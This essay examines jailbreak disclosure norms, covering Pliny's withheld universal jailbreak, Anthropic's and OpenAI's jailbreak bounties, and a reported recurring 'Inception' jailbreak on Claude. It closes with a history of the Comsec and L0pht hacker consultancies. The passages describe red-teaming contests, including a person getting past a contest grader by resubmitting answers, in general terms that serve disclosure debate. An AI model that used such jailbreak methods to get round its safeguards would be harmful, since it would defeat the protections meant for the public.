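On 24 July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak without publishing it. Pliny proposed withholding the method for a disclosure period, citing a fear that publishing it would lead to more bans on models. This was a striking change for someone who had built a reputation on posting jailbreaks within hours.

The delay doesn't look like selling out. Pliny did not cite a client or an NDA, and the stated reason makes sense. Pliny wants the public to have more access to powerful models, and the events of June suggested that a widely publicised jailbreak could leave the public with no access. Pliny had also accepted delay before. On Latent Space, while arguing that contest data should be open, Pliny allowed that organisers could release it "on delay" and keep it from a direct enemy.

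A contract could still have played some part. BT6 doesn't name its clients, and an NDA can forbid a tester from disclosing the NDA itself. Pliny also had a commercial reason to announce the jailbreak without releasing it, because Pliny leads a group that sells testing and benefits when people believe that only its members can break a model. But the July announcement doesn't require either explanation, since fear of regulation explains both the silence and its timing.

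For the public, the immediate result was much the same as under an NDA. People learned that Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but could not check the claim. The main difference is that Pliny can change course at any time without being sued, which also means that nobody can hold Pliny to a date. If the period had been 90 days, a common deadline for flaws in ordinary software, it would have ended on 22 October. It is unclear whether Pliny has since published the method.

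It is also unclear whether the labs received it, which matters more for safety. If Pliny sent them the full jailbreak in July, this was coordinated disclosure, and the delay gave them time to strengthen their models. If not, attackers learned from the announcement that a universal jailbreak existed, while the vendors didn't get the details they needed to fix it. Properly reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models takes some effort, because each company has its own way of receiving reports and some may have none. But someone with Pliny's contacts could probably reach the right people.

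For a powerful enough model, officials who wanted fewer dangerous methods on X could reasonably count July as a success, but the June order was a clumsy way to achieve it. The order gave jailbreakers a reason to keep quiet in public but no reason to tell the vendor, and it punished users for a flaw they had not caused. A rule that protected people who report privately, and allowed withdrawal only for jailbreaks that experts had confirmed to be serious, would be less likely to make jailbreakers hide their next discovery.

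Pliny could have used an approach from the June dispute, in which Moussouris read a report that the public could not see, described its contents in general terms, and gave her opinion of how serious it was. An independent expert could likewise confirm that a withheld jailbreak works and that the labs have it, without publishing any of the prompt.

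## What lab bounty programmes let testers publish

Pliny alone decided how long to withhold the July 2026 jailbreak. Testers who join an AI company's bounty programme usually have less choice, because the company writes the rules. AI companies modelled these programmes on software bug bounties, but they have more reason to keep the details private, since a jailbreak may be hard to fix and may produce dangerous instructions. Pliny and Anthropic argued publicly about this in February 2025, during the week-long challenge that Tagliabue and three other entrants completed.

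### How Anthropic ran its challenge

Anthropic wanted to test its filters for questions and answers before using them in its products. It trained them on examples that Claude wrote from a "constitution", a list of allowed kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

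An earlier prototype had withstood two months of attacks by invited testers, but it refused too many harmless requests. This makes the result less impressive, because a model that refuses nearly everything is easy to protect. The public challenge used a version that was more practical to sell.

Each of the eight questions was one level. Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and passed it if the two shared enough detail. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same target.

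The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 11 hours each on average and had nearly 900 exchanges with the model. Only six passed the seventh level, and four of those passed the eighth. Ismailov and Asanova had the universal jailbreak. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, because Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the last answer and change the approach considerably for some other questions. Tagliabue and Andres Aldana got all eight answers with methods that did not count as universal.

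The two advertised prizes came to $30,000, and Anthropic paid another $25,000 to recognise the finishers who had not qualified for them. Its partner in the challenge was HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. Asanova told HackerOne in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the challenge had shown a "high return on investment for collaborative efforts". The return was high for Anthropic, which got more than 800,000 conversations for $55,000.

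Willison was disappointed that the earlier, invitation-only test had rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The public challenge partly met this objection by offering $10,000 for passing all eight levels by any means. But an entrant who got seven detailed answers about chemical weapons still won nothing, even though a criminal might need only one. Anthropic's choice makes more sense if the main danger is a person who needs reliable help through a long project.

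### Pliny asks for the data

Pliny entered the challenge because people on Twitter kept asking for it. Pliny told Latent Space that an adapted older jailbreak got through about four levels before the website stopped showing new questions. Pliny then kept resubmitting the previous answer, and the grader kept accepting it, until the completion message appeared. Pliny posted a video and explained on Twitter what had happened.

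Anthropic replied, again by Pliny's account, that it had fixed a fault in the interface and that its servers showed no winner so far. It invited people to keep trying. Not declaring Pliny the winner was reasonable, since Pliny had not answered the last four questions and did not claim to have. But Pliny had been sent back to the first level through no fault of Pliny's own, and saw little reason to repeat the work without pay.

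Pliny then asked whether Anthropic would publish the attacks it was "farming from the community for free", and refused to continue unless it did. Anthropic added the prizes on 5 February. Pliny had expected the company to offer money, but still stayed out. Pliny said the contest ended "with no open sourcing of data".

The timing suggests that the complaint may have helped bring about the prizes, although Anthropic gave no reason for adding them. In its account of the results, Anthropic does not mention the interface fault or the request for data. It describes the purpose of the challenge as gathering data and making the filters more robust before using them in products. Pliny had objected to this same use, which Anthropic describes more favourably.

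Anthropic asked for a single jailbreak that worked on every level. It had used the same standard in the earlier test and explained it when the challenge opened, so one podcast host's complaint that it had unfairly changed the requirements is weak. Pliny raised a better point by asking what counts as one jailbreak when the conversation has several turns and the question keeps changing. Anthropic's borderline ruling on Senft-Grupp shows that the answer was partly a matter of judgement.

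Pliny also complained that the grader often passed bad answers and failed good ones. Anthropic later checked its records and found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if Anthropic had run the grader again. This suggests that the grading was fair between contestants, but it doesn't show how often a chemist would have agreed with the grader, which matters more for judging how dangerous the answers were.

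### What Anthropic could have released

Anthropic could not have safely published the winning conversations, even with the answers removed, because the prompts might still have worked on Claude or another company's model.

That reason is much weaker for the hundreds of thousands of attempts that failed. The questions also differed in how much harm an answer could do. The first, which Willison quoted, asked about safety precautions. Anthropic might reply that an expert could learn from a failed attack where the filters nearly broke, and that entrants may not have agreed to have their conversations published. It could have addressed the second concern by asking for permission when people signed up.

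Anthropic could also have given the complete data to an outside body, as the organisers of Gray Swan's injection contest later did with the British and American government institutes. Alternatively, it could have set a date for publishing the attacks after it had retired the filters. Pliny was willing to accept a delay, so the two sides may have been closer than they seemed in their argument on Twitter.

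How long such a delay should last depends on how quickly a company can fix a jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could rapidly adapt the constitution to cover new attacks and, outside a contest, watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters. If that is right, a few months of secrecy should be enough for most attacks on the filters, and a company that says it repairs jailbreaks quickly can't easily justify keeping them secret for years.

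Later evidence is less encouraging. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that an automated method published by Davies and colleagues in February 2026 began a period in which jailbreaks were easier to find. CNAS reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. When skilled testers can find a new jailbreak that quickly, fixing the last one doesn't make it safe to publish the details of a whole class of attacks. But keeping one jailbreak secret also protects the public less, because somebody else may soon find another.

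Davies's team published its general method, although it tests models in cooperation with the companies that make them. So a contract with a lab doesn't have to stop a tester from publishing research. But a government institute has more bargaining power than a hobbyist, and it can explain a weakness in general terms without releasing a prompt people could paste.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms compared

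OpenAI set stricter terms in July 2025, when it offered a bounty for jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI was mainly worried that the agent might help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent bounty, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Members of the public | People OpenAI invited, or accepted after they applied |
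| Task | Eight questions about chemical weapons | Ten questions about biological and chemical dangers |
| Prize for the first universal jailbreak | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Prize for the first complete set of answers by other means | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rules on publishing | Anthropic asked entrants to follow its "Responsible Disclosure Policy" | An NDA covered prompts, answers, findings and communications |

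The prizes were nearly the same, so OpenAI's testers got little extra money for their silence. In return, they mostly got permission to attack the model and a chance to win a prize.

Under OpenAI's terms, a tester could not reveal even that a jailbreak existed unless OpenAI agreed. Anthropic's challenge allowed much more public argument. Pliny could post a video of the interface fault while the contest was running, and the winners' names and broad methods came out within days. A tester who found a similar fault in OpenAI's programme would probably have had to report it privately and leave OpenAI to tell the other contestants.

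OpenAI had some good reasons for secrecy. It was testing a product already in use, while Anthropic had built a separate demonstration, and instructions for making a biological weapon could do enormous harm. But those reasons apply mainly to the prompts and answers. OpenAI could have let testers say they had taken part, how many questions they had got through, and whether the company had fixed what they reported. None of that would help a terrorist much, and it would give customers information that didn't come from the company's marketing.

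When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it listed the kinds of cyber harm that the model's filters are and are not meant to prevent. It also published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it was developing with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models so they can secure their software. A bounty programme could use a scale like this to decide what testers may publish and when. Testers might be allowed to publish a minor jailbreak at once, a moderate one after a deadline, and only the existence and rating of a severe one.

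Someone other than the company would need to rate a jailbreak's severity, at least when the tester disagrees with the company's rating. Otherwise, the company would have reason to call the jailbreak trivial when officials ask about it and severe when the tester wants to publish.

### A jailbreak that came back

If a company keeps a jailbreak private and later says the problem is fixed, outsiders usually cannot check. One example comes from a complaint about Anthropic. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that a security researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak large language models, working with collaborators at SEI CERT, the computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Two worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

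Shortly before Anthropic went public, the researcher retried one of them and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic has not answered the reports and that even a crude list of banned phrases would have stopped the attack. The article also links the jailbreak to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside computer systems, but a chatbot answering forbidden questions and an agent breaking into a computer can have quite different causes.

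iGuRu.gr points readers to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. AInauten, a news site, credits the jailbreaks in that article to Dave Kuszmar, who is therefore probably the researcher in question.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had already described the jailbreak, called "Inception", in general terms on 25 April 2025 and publicly warned that it affected several companies' services. Anthropic had therefore had more than 19 months to deal with it.

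This is the researcher's account, and "resolved" may have been true when Anthropic wrote it. A company can train one model to resist an attack and then release a newer one that doesn't. The answers may also have been less dangerous than they sound. iGuRu.gr's examples include recipes for Molotov cocktails, which are easy to find elsewhere, and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant, which hardly anybody could follow. But if the same words did work again, Anthropic missed an easy test, which is to save every reported jailbreak and run them all against each new model before release.

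The researcher could make this complaint only because no agreement prevented it. A tester bound by terms like those of OpenAI's 2025 bounty could have rerun the old prompts and found that they still worked, but could have told only OpenAI. If OpenAI did not reply, the public would have heard nothing. An NDA should therefore at least let testers speak when the company has not answered a report within a fixed period, or when a jailbreak it has called fixed works again. They could do so without publishing the prompt.

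### Protection for people who test without permission

Many jailbreakers never sign an agreement, but a company can still close their accounts or threaten to sue them. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked AI companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow reasonable rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

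The second promise probably matters more to hobbyists, who are more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. It is also harder for a company to keep, because a researcher asking a chatbot about nerve agents looks much like a poisoner, who could easily claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could give suspended users a proper appeal.

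Vetting would help academics most, but it could work badly for people like the first jailbreakers on Twitter, many of whom had no institution to vouch for them. An appeal is fairer to them if a person reads it and the company explains its decision. Neither vetting nor appeals would help someone who has signed an NDA, because a company that agrees not to punish unauthorised research could still enforce the contract.

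A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three measures for handling flaws in AI systems after someone finds them: a standard reporting form, a programme at each developer that accepts reports of a wide range of flaws and protects the people who submit them, and a central body that passes reports on to every company that might be affected.

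The last proposal would help with jailbreaks such as Inception, which worked on several companies' products. A hobbyist who finds one has to report it to each company and chase replies, which even Shen and colleagues mostly did not get. A central body could do that work and publish how long each company took to respond. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence agencies would want to steal, so it would need better security than a typical university office has.

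The CERT Coordination Center already does part of this job, as its note on Inception shows. But a note can't make a company answer its email, and if the December complaint is accurate, the publicity that followed couldn't either.

### Transluce's 60-day limit

A testing organisation can also set its own publishing terms before it finds anything. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this in detail in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires independent evaluators to publish such rules.

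The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, it must give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and it must have a feasible, specific technical fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with weaknesses that could help with serious cyber or biological attacks. Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, extremism and harm to users' mental health.

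Suppose Transluce tests a companion chatbot and finds that it agrees with users who describe paranoid delusions and has a universal jailbreak. Transluce would normally tell the developer about the jailbreak first. If the product was already public, Transluce would "generally not withhold public disclosure for longer than 60 days", unless both sides agreed to wait and the developer was making a real effort to fix the jailbreak. Transluce could also warn other developers if it thought the jailbreak would work on their models.

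Under the policy, it would decide case by case whether to give the developer early notice of the flattery, based on whether the developer can and will fix the problem soon and whether secrecy would make people safer. In this example, immediate publication would probably be better, because a family choosing a chatbot for a vulnerable relative would benefit from knowing about the flattery, while a criminal would gain almost nothing.

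This distinction is sensible and would improve many arguments about jailbreaks, but universal jailbreaks fit awkwardly in the security group. The definition requires a feasible, specific fix, and companies often argue that jailbreaks should stay private because no such fix exists. A developer could therefore argue that a jailbreak of its model falls outside the 60-day rule. Transluce could prevent this by stating that the deadline applies to universal jailbreaks even if the developer doesn't know how to fix them.

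The exceptions are also wide. Transluce may withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good, especially for models that people can download. It may also keep some attacks private to test later whether a fix works. This is a good use of secrecy because a developer that has seen every test prompt can train its model to resist those prompts and little else.

The exception for binding agreements could matter most. Transluce may sign NDAs to get special access to a system, and it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as those NDAs allow. BT6 makes a similar compromise with its clients. Transluce is more precise about what it will do in other cases, so it is easier to tell if it breaks its word. This would be easier still if Transluce marked every report where a client's NDA changed what it published.

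Transluce can also put pressure on companies by refusing early notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against them. Such a developer could learn about a jailbreak at the same time as everyone else. This gives companies a reason to adopt the protections that Longpre and colleagues asked for, but the threat is credible only if Transluce would publish a serious jailbreak without warning. Companies know that it probably shouldn't do this for the most dangerous ones.

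### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Employees usually know more than contest entrants about how well a model's safeguards work, and they have more to lose by talking. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A jailbreaker who joins a lab's staff may face similar limits, though none of the three was a former hobbyist jailbreaker.

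The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers reject this and say that OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

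Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule, and the rule may have been too strict for people whose work included helping an outside evaluator. To judge the dismissals fairly, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, whether anyone had approved it, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Those details are probably confidential too, which favours OpenAI because it can cite an investigation that outsiders can't read.

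The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. These three lost their jobs, whereas a contest entrant who breaks the rules might lose a prize. Colleagues who aren't sure what the policy allows may now tell evaluators less, even when the information would help and OpenAI wouldn't have objected. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing what its staff may tell outside evaluators without asking first, and by letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.

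## Two hacker groups that became consultancies: Comsec and @stake

In the 1990s, two groups of American hackers tried to turn their skills into businesses. Three members of the Legion of Doom, one of the best-known groups of the time, founded the consultancy Comsec Data Security in Houston in 1991. It had closed by the end of 1993. The L0pht, a Boston group, merged into a new consultancy called @stake in January 2000, and several of its members went on to long careers in industry and government.

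### From the Legion of Doom to Comsec

A hacker who called himself Lex Luthor started the Legion of Doom in 1984 and named it after a gang of comic-book villains. Chris Goggans, who had used the name Erik Bloodaxe, recalled in *Interview with Erik Bloodaxe* (Gilboa, 1994) that members taught each other on long conference calls. He thought everybody learned faster when they shared what they knew. The group also gave away four issues of a technical journal about operating systems and networks.

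Some members broke the law. By June 1991, police had arrested about 12 former members for hacking-related crimes, and three were in jail, according to an article from the trade paper Computerworld reprinted in *PWN/Part02* (Dispater, 1991), a news round-up in the hacker magazine Phrack. None of Comsec's founders had been charged. The Secret Service had searched Goggans's home in March 1990, but he had expected the visit, tidied up and left out some brochures about becoming an agent.

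The Legion recruited a last round of specialists partly with consulting in mind, and dissolved once the founders of Comsec were serious about the company. Goggans told Gilboa that they had been spreading their knowledge in free text files and now planned to "spread the knowledge around the corporate world for money". That is close to what people usually mean by selling out, but Goggans also said the founders had promised to bring in the other active members when the company needed more consultants. He didn't think anybody should still be breaking into computers at 35.

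Goggans's partners were Scott Chasin, who later founded the Bugtraq mailing list, Kenyon Shulman, and Robert Cupps, a former securities trader who had never been a hacker. They offered to break into a client's systems with permission, review its security and train its staff, and they also planned to sell security products. A Comsec (1991) press release of 11 June called this a "full-scale security package" and mentioned the Legion of Doom. Ellis reported in TIME that the founders claimed to have succeeded in 80% of their attempts to get into computer networks. This was awkward advertising, because it was also evidence that they had spent years breaking into systems without permission.

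Comsec had no clients when it opened in May 1991, according to *Gang War in Cyberspace* (Slatalla and Quittner, 1994). To find clients, the founders searched underground bulletin boards for the names of companies that hackers had broken into, then called those companies to offer help. A manager who got such a call from former members of the Legion of Doom could easily have taken it for a threat.

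The TIME article brought in business. A telecommunications industry consultant paid $5,000 in advance for research into recent telephone failures. By 24 June, Chasin was telling Computerworld that Comsec had three contracts with Fortune 500 companies. This may have been true, since Comsec had been open for more than a month, but he had an obvious reason to make a new firm sound busy.

### Why the security trade shunned Comsec

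Computerworld found one security consultant, Norman Sutton of Leemah Datacom, who liked Comsec's approach and was close to signing a distribution deal. The likely customers it quoted were much less keen. John Blackley, head of information security at a Kentucky holding company, asked whether a bank should hire a safecracker as a guard. He said he might reconsider if the founders stayed out of trouble for five to ten years. Tom Peletier of General Motors said his company would not hire them because nobody should give an unknown firm complete access to their systems.

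Goggans told a newspaper that Comsec didn't have those keys, but that he could think of at least four people who did. He offered to test General Motors for free if it promised not to prosecute. If he was right about the four people, General Motors badly needed the test. But Peletier was worried about trust rather than skill. A client has to let a tester into its systems and can't easily check what else the tester does there. Goggans's claim to know people who already had access probably didn't ease that worry.

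Comsec then made the problem worse. At least six security consultants told Computerworld in July 1991 that Comsec had tricked them. A man who called himself Karl Stevens, and said he was a vice president of the Houston software company Landmark Graphics, had asked them for detailed, priced proposals for a security review. He wanted the proposals sent overnight to an address that turned out to be the home of two of Comsec's founders. Consultants who called the number he had left always got a busy signal.

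Chasin called this "competitive shopping" in *Ex-Hackers' Tactics Attracting Criticism* (Abernathy, 1991), and suspected that competitors were using the story to drive Comsec out of business. Landmark's chief financial officer, Hardie Morgan, said the caller had known nonpublic details about the company's computers. Chasin replied that the description was generic. Landmark then reviewed its security and found that outsiders had been using one of its lines to reach the Internet. Nobody produced evidence that Comsec was involved.

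The consultants agreed that people in their business often posed as customers to learn about competitors, but they objected that Comsec had used a real company's name. Goggans thought a firm without his history would have faced no consequences for doing the same, and he was probably right. But Comsec, open for less than three months, was asking customers to believe that its founders had stopped deceiving people. Morgan told Computerworld that they might not be hacking anymore, "but they haven't changed the way they operate".

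Goggans worked hard to repair the damage. In an interview for the trade magazine ISPNews, which Phrack reprinted as *Phrack Profile of Chris Goggans* (Spitz, 1991), he said he now considered unauthorised entry wrong. He had once thought people were entitled to see any information that affected them, including credit and telephone records, but now thought the public was entitled only to what it could get legally. He also argued that people who wanted to steal a company's secrets would not have bothered to incorporate. At the end of the interview, ISPNews announced that he would answer readers' questions in every other issue, in a column called "Hackers' Mailbag".

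His first proper article never appeared there. It advised companies on setting up connections to two commercial data networks and gave examples of how hackers had got in before. In *Packet Switched Network Security* (Goggans, 1993), he wrote that the editor had sent the article to an advisory board, which Goggans couldn't find mentioned in any earlier issue. One member was William Cook, the federal prosecutor Goggans blamed for the Secret Service search of his home. Another was William Murray, a consultant at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, who had loudly walked out before one of Goggans's talks and had warned ISPNews readers against working "in a profession populated by rogues".

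According to Goggans, the magazine didn't show Murray the article because his answer was predictable. Cook found it well written and informative but opposed publication for legal reasons he did not specify. The security consultant Winn Schwartau wanted it published. Another reader thought it was useless to professionals but very useful to hackers.

A copy somehow reached the telephone company Sprint, which ran one of the two networks. In January 1992 Sprint wrote to Goggans that the article was inaccurate and libellous, and that some of its information came from violating the company's property rights. Goggans mocked the letter for calling him a liar and a thief at once. Both accusations could be true, since an article can contain stolen facts and mistakes. But the result was hard to defend. Goggans had tried to warn the trade, which distrusted him for sharing secrets with hackers, and in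 March 1993 he published the warning in Phrack for hackers to read.

Goggans told Gilboa that large accounting firms had threatened to stop advertising in magazines that covered Comsec. The head of a security association had promised him a place at a conference, then dropped him and didn't tell him until a month before the event. Without speaking invitations, Comsec couldn't justify the cost of travelling to conferences, and its competitors used its absence to warn customers that the founders were crooks. A large oil company had approved a lucrative multi-year contract but, before signing, told Comsec that it did not do business with criminals.

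This account is one-sided and comes from someone who had lost his savings. The firms he blamed also had a motive, because they sold similar services. But Blackley and Peletier, neither of whom worked for a competitor, had turned against Comsec by June 1991, before the Landmark story broke. Some of the distrust therefore arose without the large firms, though they may have spread it.

### The rival hackers who tapped Comsec's phones

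Comsec also had enemies in the underground, whose hostility began with an earlier dispute rather than with the business. Mark Abene, a New York teenager who knew a great deal about telephone systems, had lost his place in the Legion of Doom after a quarrel with Goggans. In 1989 he and some friends formed a rival group, MOD, which usually stood for Masters of Deception.

According to Slatalla and Quittner, the feud became much worse in 1990, when a Texan on a conference call used a racist slur about another caller, John Lee, a black hacker from Brooklyn who belonged to MOD. Goggans said he had not been on the line. But in early 1991, Lee saw that Goggans had run MOD's history of itself through a program that turned it into a mocking imitation of black speech. Goggans said he had simply found this funny.

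Lee and others called Goggans repeatedly, and he believed Lee had also switched his long-distance carrier without his knowledge. Slatalla and Quittner write that Goggans thought a security company could help prevent such harassment, so the feud was one reason he started Comsec.

In the summer of 1991, Lee got into the telephone company's computer in Houston and listened to calls at Comsec, where Goggans worked. During one call, Craig Neidorf, who had co-edited Phrack, complained to Goggans of prank calls to his father's house. Goggans said it sounded like something Lee would do. Lee, who was listening, called Goggans on a second line and agreed that it did.

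The weakness was in the telephone company's system, which Comsec didn't control. But customers were unlikely to care whose system was at fault if they heard that outsiders were listening to a security company's calls. Goggans reported Lee to the FBI.

Investigators had been building a case against MOD for some time, so it is unclear how much his call contributed. In July 1992 a grand jury indicted five members. In a press release reprinted in *PWN/Part 2* (Datastream Cowboy, 1992), the government accused them of, among other things, breaking into computers to harass rival hackers, and put one telephone company's losses at about $370,000. All five pleaded guilty, and Abene received a sentence of a year and a day, according to a news report in Phrack.

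Calling the FBI probably hurt Goggans's standing among hackers more than charging for advice did. A mock list of the "top ten" informers, said to come from an advertisement for the hacker convention HoHoCon, later ranked Chasin second and Goggans third. It also ranked a member of MOD eighth, so it may have been mostly a joke.

### How Comsec ran out of money

Goggans had put everything he had into the company, including shares that were supposed to pay for his education. Chasin and Cupps ran out of money too, and the sales staff were struggling to close deals. Goggans thought the larger firms had beaten Comsec because they could hold out even if they weren't making money. He was surely right that Comsec needed time. Blackley had wanted five to ten years of good behaviour, and the founders' savings could not last nearly that long.

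There is little public record of Comsec's clients, so it is hard to say whether the company did good work. Goggans had tried to publish, but the trade press refused to print his work, so the founders certainly hadn't gained respectability by staying silent.

He went back to giving information away. When he took over Phrack, he made it free to amateur computer hobbyists but required companies, government bodies and police to register and pay. By his account, only one did, and he used the magazine to name some of the others who were reading it without paying. He was flexible about hackers who had taken jobs in the field. Many in the underground had, and he would have lost a good part of his readership by treating them all as the enemy.

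### The L0pht embarrasses Microsoft

The L0pht had a looser relationship with both the law and the underground. In Decipher's *We got to be cool about this*, Chris Wysopal, who called himself Weld Pond, recalled meeting some of his future colleagues on The Works, a bulletin board that anyone could join. Before the group became famous for publishing flaws, one of them, Brian Oblivion, also ran a more selective board with better technical files that he didn't want everyone to see.

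By the late 1990s the L0pht was publishing advisories, which describe a security flaw and its consequences, and running a news site called the Hacker News Network. It also took on numerous consulting projects, according to an IBM profile of Cris Thomas, the member known as Space Rogue. So the group was earning money from its skills while still independent, which makes it harder to say exactly when it could have sold out.

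The L0pht's main target was Microsoft. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* explains that software companies often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that the real threat came from hackers. The L0pht took "making the theoretical practical" as its motto. If it released a program that exploited a flaw, customers could see the problem without having to understand it.

In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a tool that let an administrator copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT computer. Microsoft, which was selling NT as a more secure alternative to the older Unix operating system, replied that the tool did not reveal a flaw and merely showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts. The L0pht's own program, L0phtCrack, recovered the actual passwords. The group presented it as a way for administrators to help users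 who had forgotten their passwords, but anyone who ran it could also see how poorly Windows protected them.

Goerzen and Coleman describe a talk that summer at Black Hat, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where a hacker known as Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, kept interrupting from the audience to say that part of the talk was wrong. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft employees took Hobbit to dinner, along with the consultant Yobie Benjamin and the L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge.

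Benjamin called the dinner a good first effort. Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes because the Microsoft people were "so not getting it". Microsoft's NT marketing director then told a trade paper that hackers provided a service and that the company was listening. A couple of weeks later, members of the L0pht sent several mailing lists a message titled "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht" that included insults, technical details and a new version of L0phtCrack.

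This suggests that critics can meet with a vendor and still speak out against it. But the guests at the dinner didn't depend on Microsoft for a living. The company had offered them only attention and a meal, so they had little reason to keep quiet.

Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, went further in 1998 with Back Orifice, a program that let people with little skill control someone else's Windows computer, with or without the owner's consent. Microsoft called this irresponsible. Deth Veggie, a member of the group, answered that Microsoft had sold a "digital sieve" and invited the public to judge "which one of us looks better in black". The reply was clever, but it didn't help people whose computers were attacked with the program before Microsoft had fixed anything. The L0pht's password tool at least had an ordinary use for administrators.

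### Thirty minutes to bring down the Internet

In May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified to a US Senate committee under their hacker names. Most people remembered their boast that a single member could knock out the American part of the Internet in half an hour. LinuxSecurity's *L0pht Heavy Industries* still introduced them with that boast when they went into business two years later.

The testimony helped the L0pht more than it helped the country's security, at least at first. *A disaster foretold*, a 2015 retrospective on the warnings of that period, concludes that officials in Washington and elsewhere failed to deal forcefully with the problems as they spread. But senators had treated hackers called Mudge and Space Rogue as expert witnesses, so a bank could reasonably feel safer taking advice from such people too.

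The "grey hat" label also helped. Goggans had tried to win customers by saying he had been wrong and had changed. Mudge and others instead promoted a type of hacker who probed systems without bad intentions, to learn how to protect them. This let respectable people hire hackers without asking them to apologise. The label also blurred important differences, since a hacker who tests a program on a computer at home and one who enters a stranger's network can both say they mean well.

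Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers earned their professional standing through this mixture of open publication, publicity stunts, work with journalists and new labels. They base their history on archives and dozens of interviews. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was there for much of it, thinks they captured the period very well. Their emphasis on what hackers did usefully corrects the idea that companies changed their minds on their own, though people recalling their own successful campaign may give themselves too much of the credit.

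Comsec is a good test of the argument because its founders also courted the press, with early success, and had technical skills that Computerworld's critics didn't dispute. But they had no widely used tool or record of public advisories by which customers could judge them, and the Legion's past arrests and the Landmark affair gave people reasons to stay away. The market had also changed by the time the L0pht became a business. Companies were rushing onto the web and spending heavily to fix the year 2000 date problem, so Comsec might have done much better in 1999.

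### What @stake offered the L0pht

@stake started in January 2000 with $10 million from Battery Ventures, a venture capital firm. It planned to advise some of the world's largest banks and hospitals, according to LinuxSecurity. The L0pht's members became its research group. Most of them had been hacking in their spare time while working ordinary jobs, and @stake offered them salaries to do the same research full time. It sold mainly advice, so it could present itself as independent of the companies that made security products.

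The money let @stake hire experienced managers and wait for large clients, which Comsec could never do. It also meant that the research had to help earn a return. As a consultancy, @stake wanted software companies as customers, so it was less free to annoy them than a group that shared the rent on a workshop.

@stake continued to publish advisories, including some about Microsoft's products. It generally gave the vendor time to prepare a fix first, and it later helped write industry rules for disclosure. The public could still read about the flaws, though usually later and with less ridicule of the vendor. Users may have been safer when the advisory and the fix came out together.

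The Hacker News Network did not last long after the merger, and neither did Thomas's job at @stake. Advisories showed clients how good the firm's researchers were, but a daily news site for hackers was less useful to clients such as banks and could easily embarrass them. For people outside the company, the site was probably the clearest loss, because other researchers were also publishing flaws, but few people had the L0pht's contacts and wrote about the underground from within.

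### The charge of selling out

Some hackers refused to follow the L0pht into business and, according to Goerzen and Coleman, revolted against what they saw as co-optation. Some put their skills to political use, and others formed an "anti-security" movement that opposed publishing flaws and attacked professional hackers' systems. These critics disagreed about what was wrong. A political activist might object that @stake protected banks instead of dissidents, while an anti-security hacker might object to it disclosing flaws to anyone.

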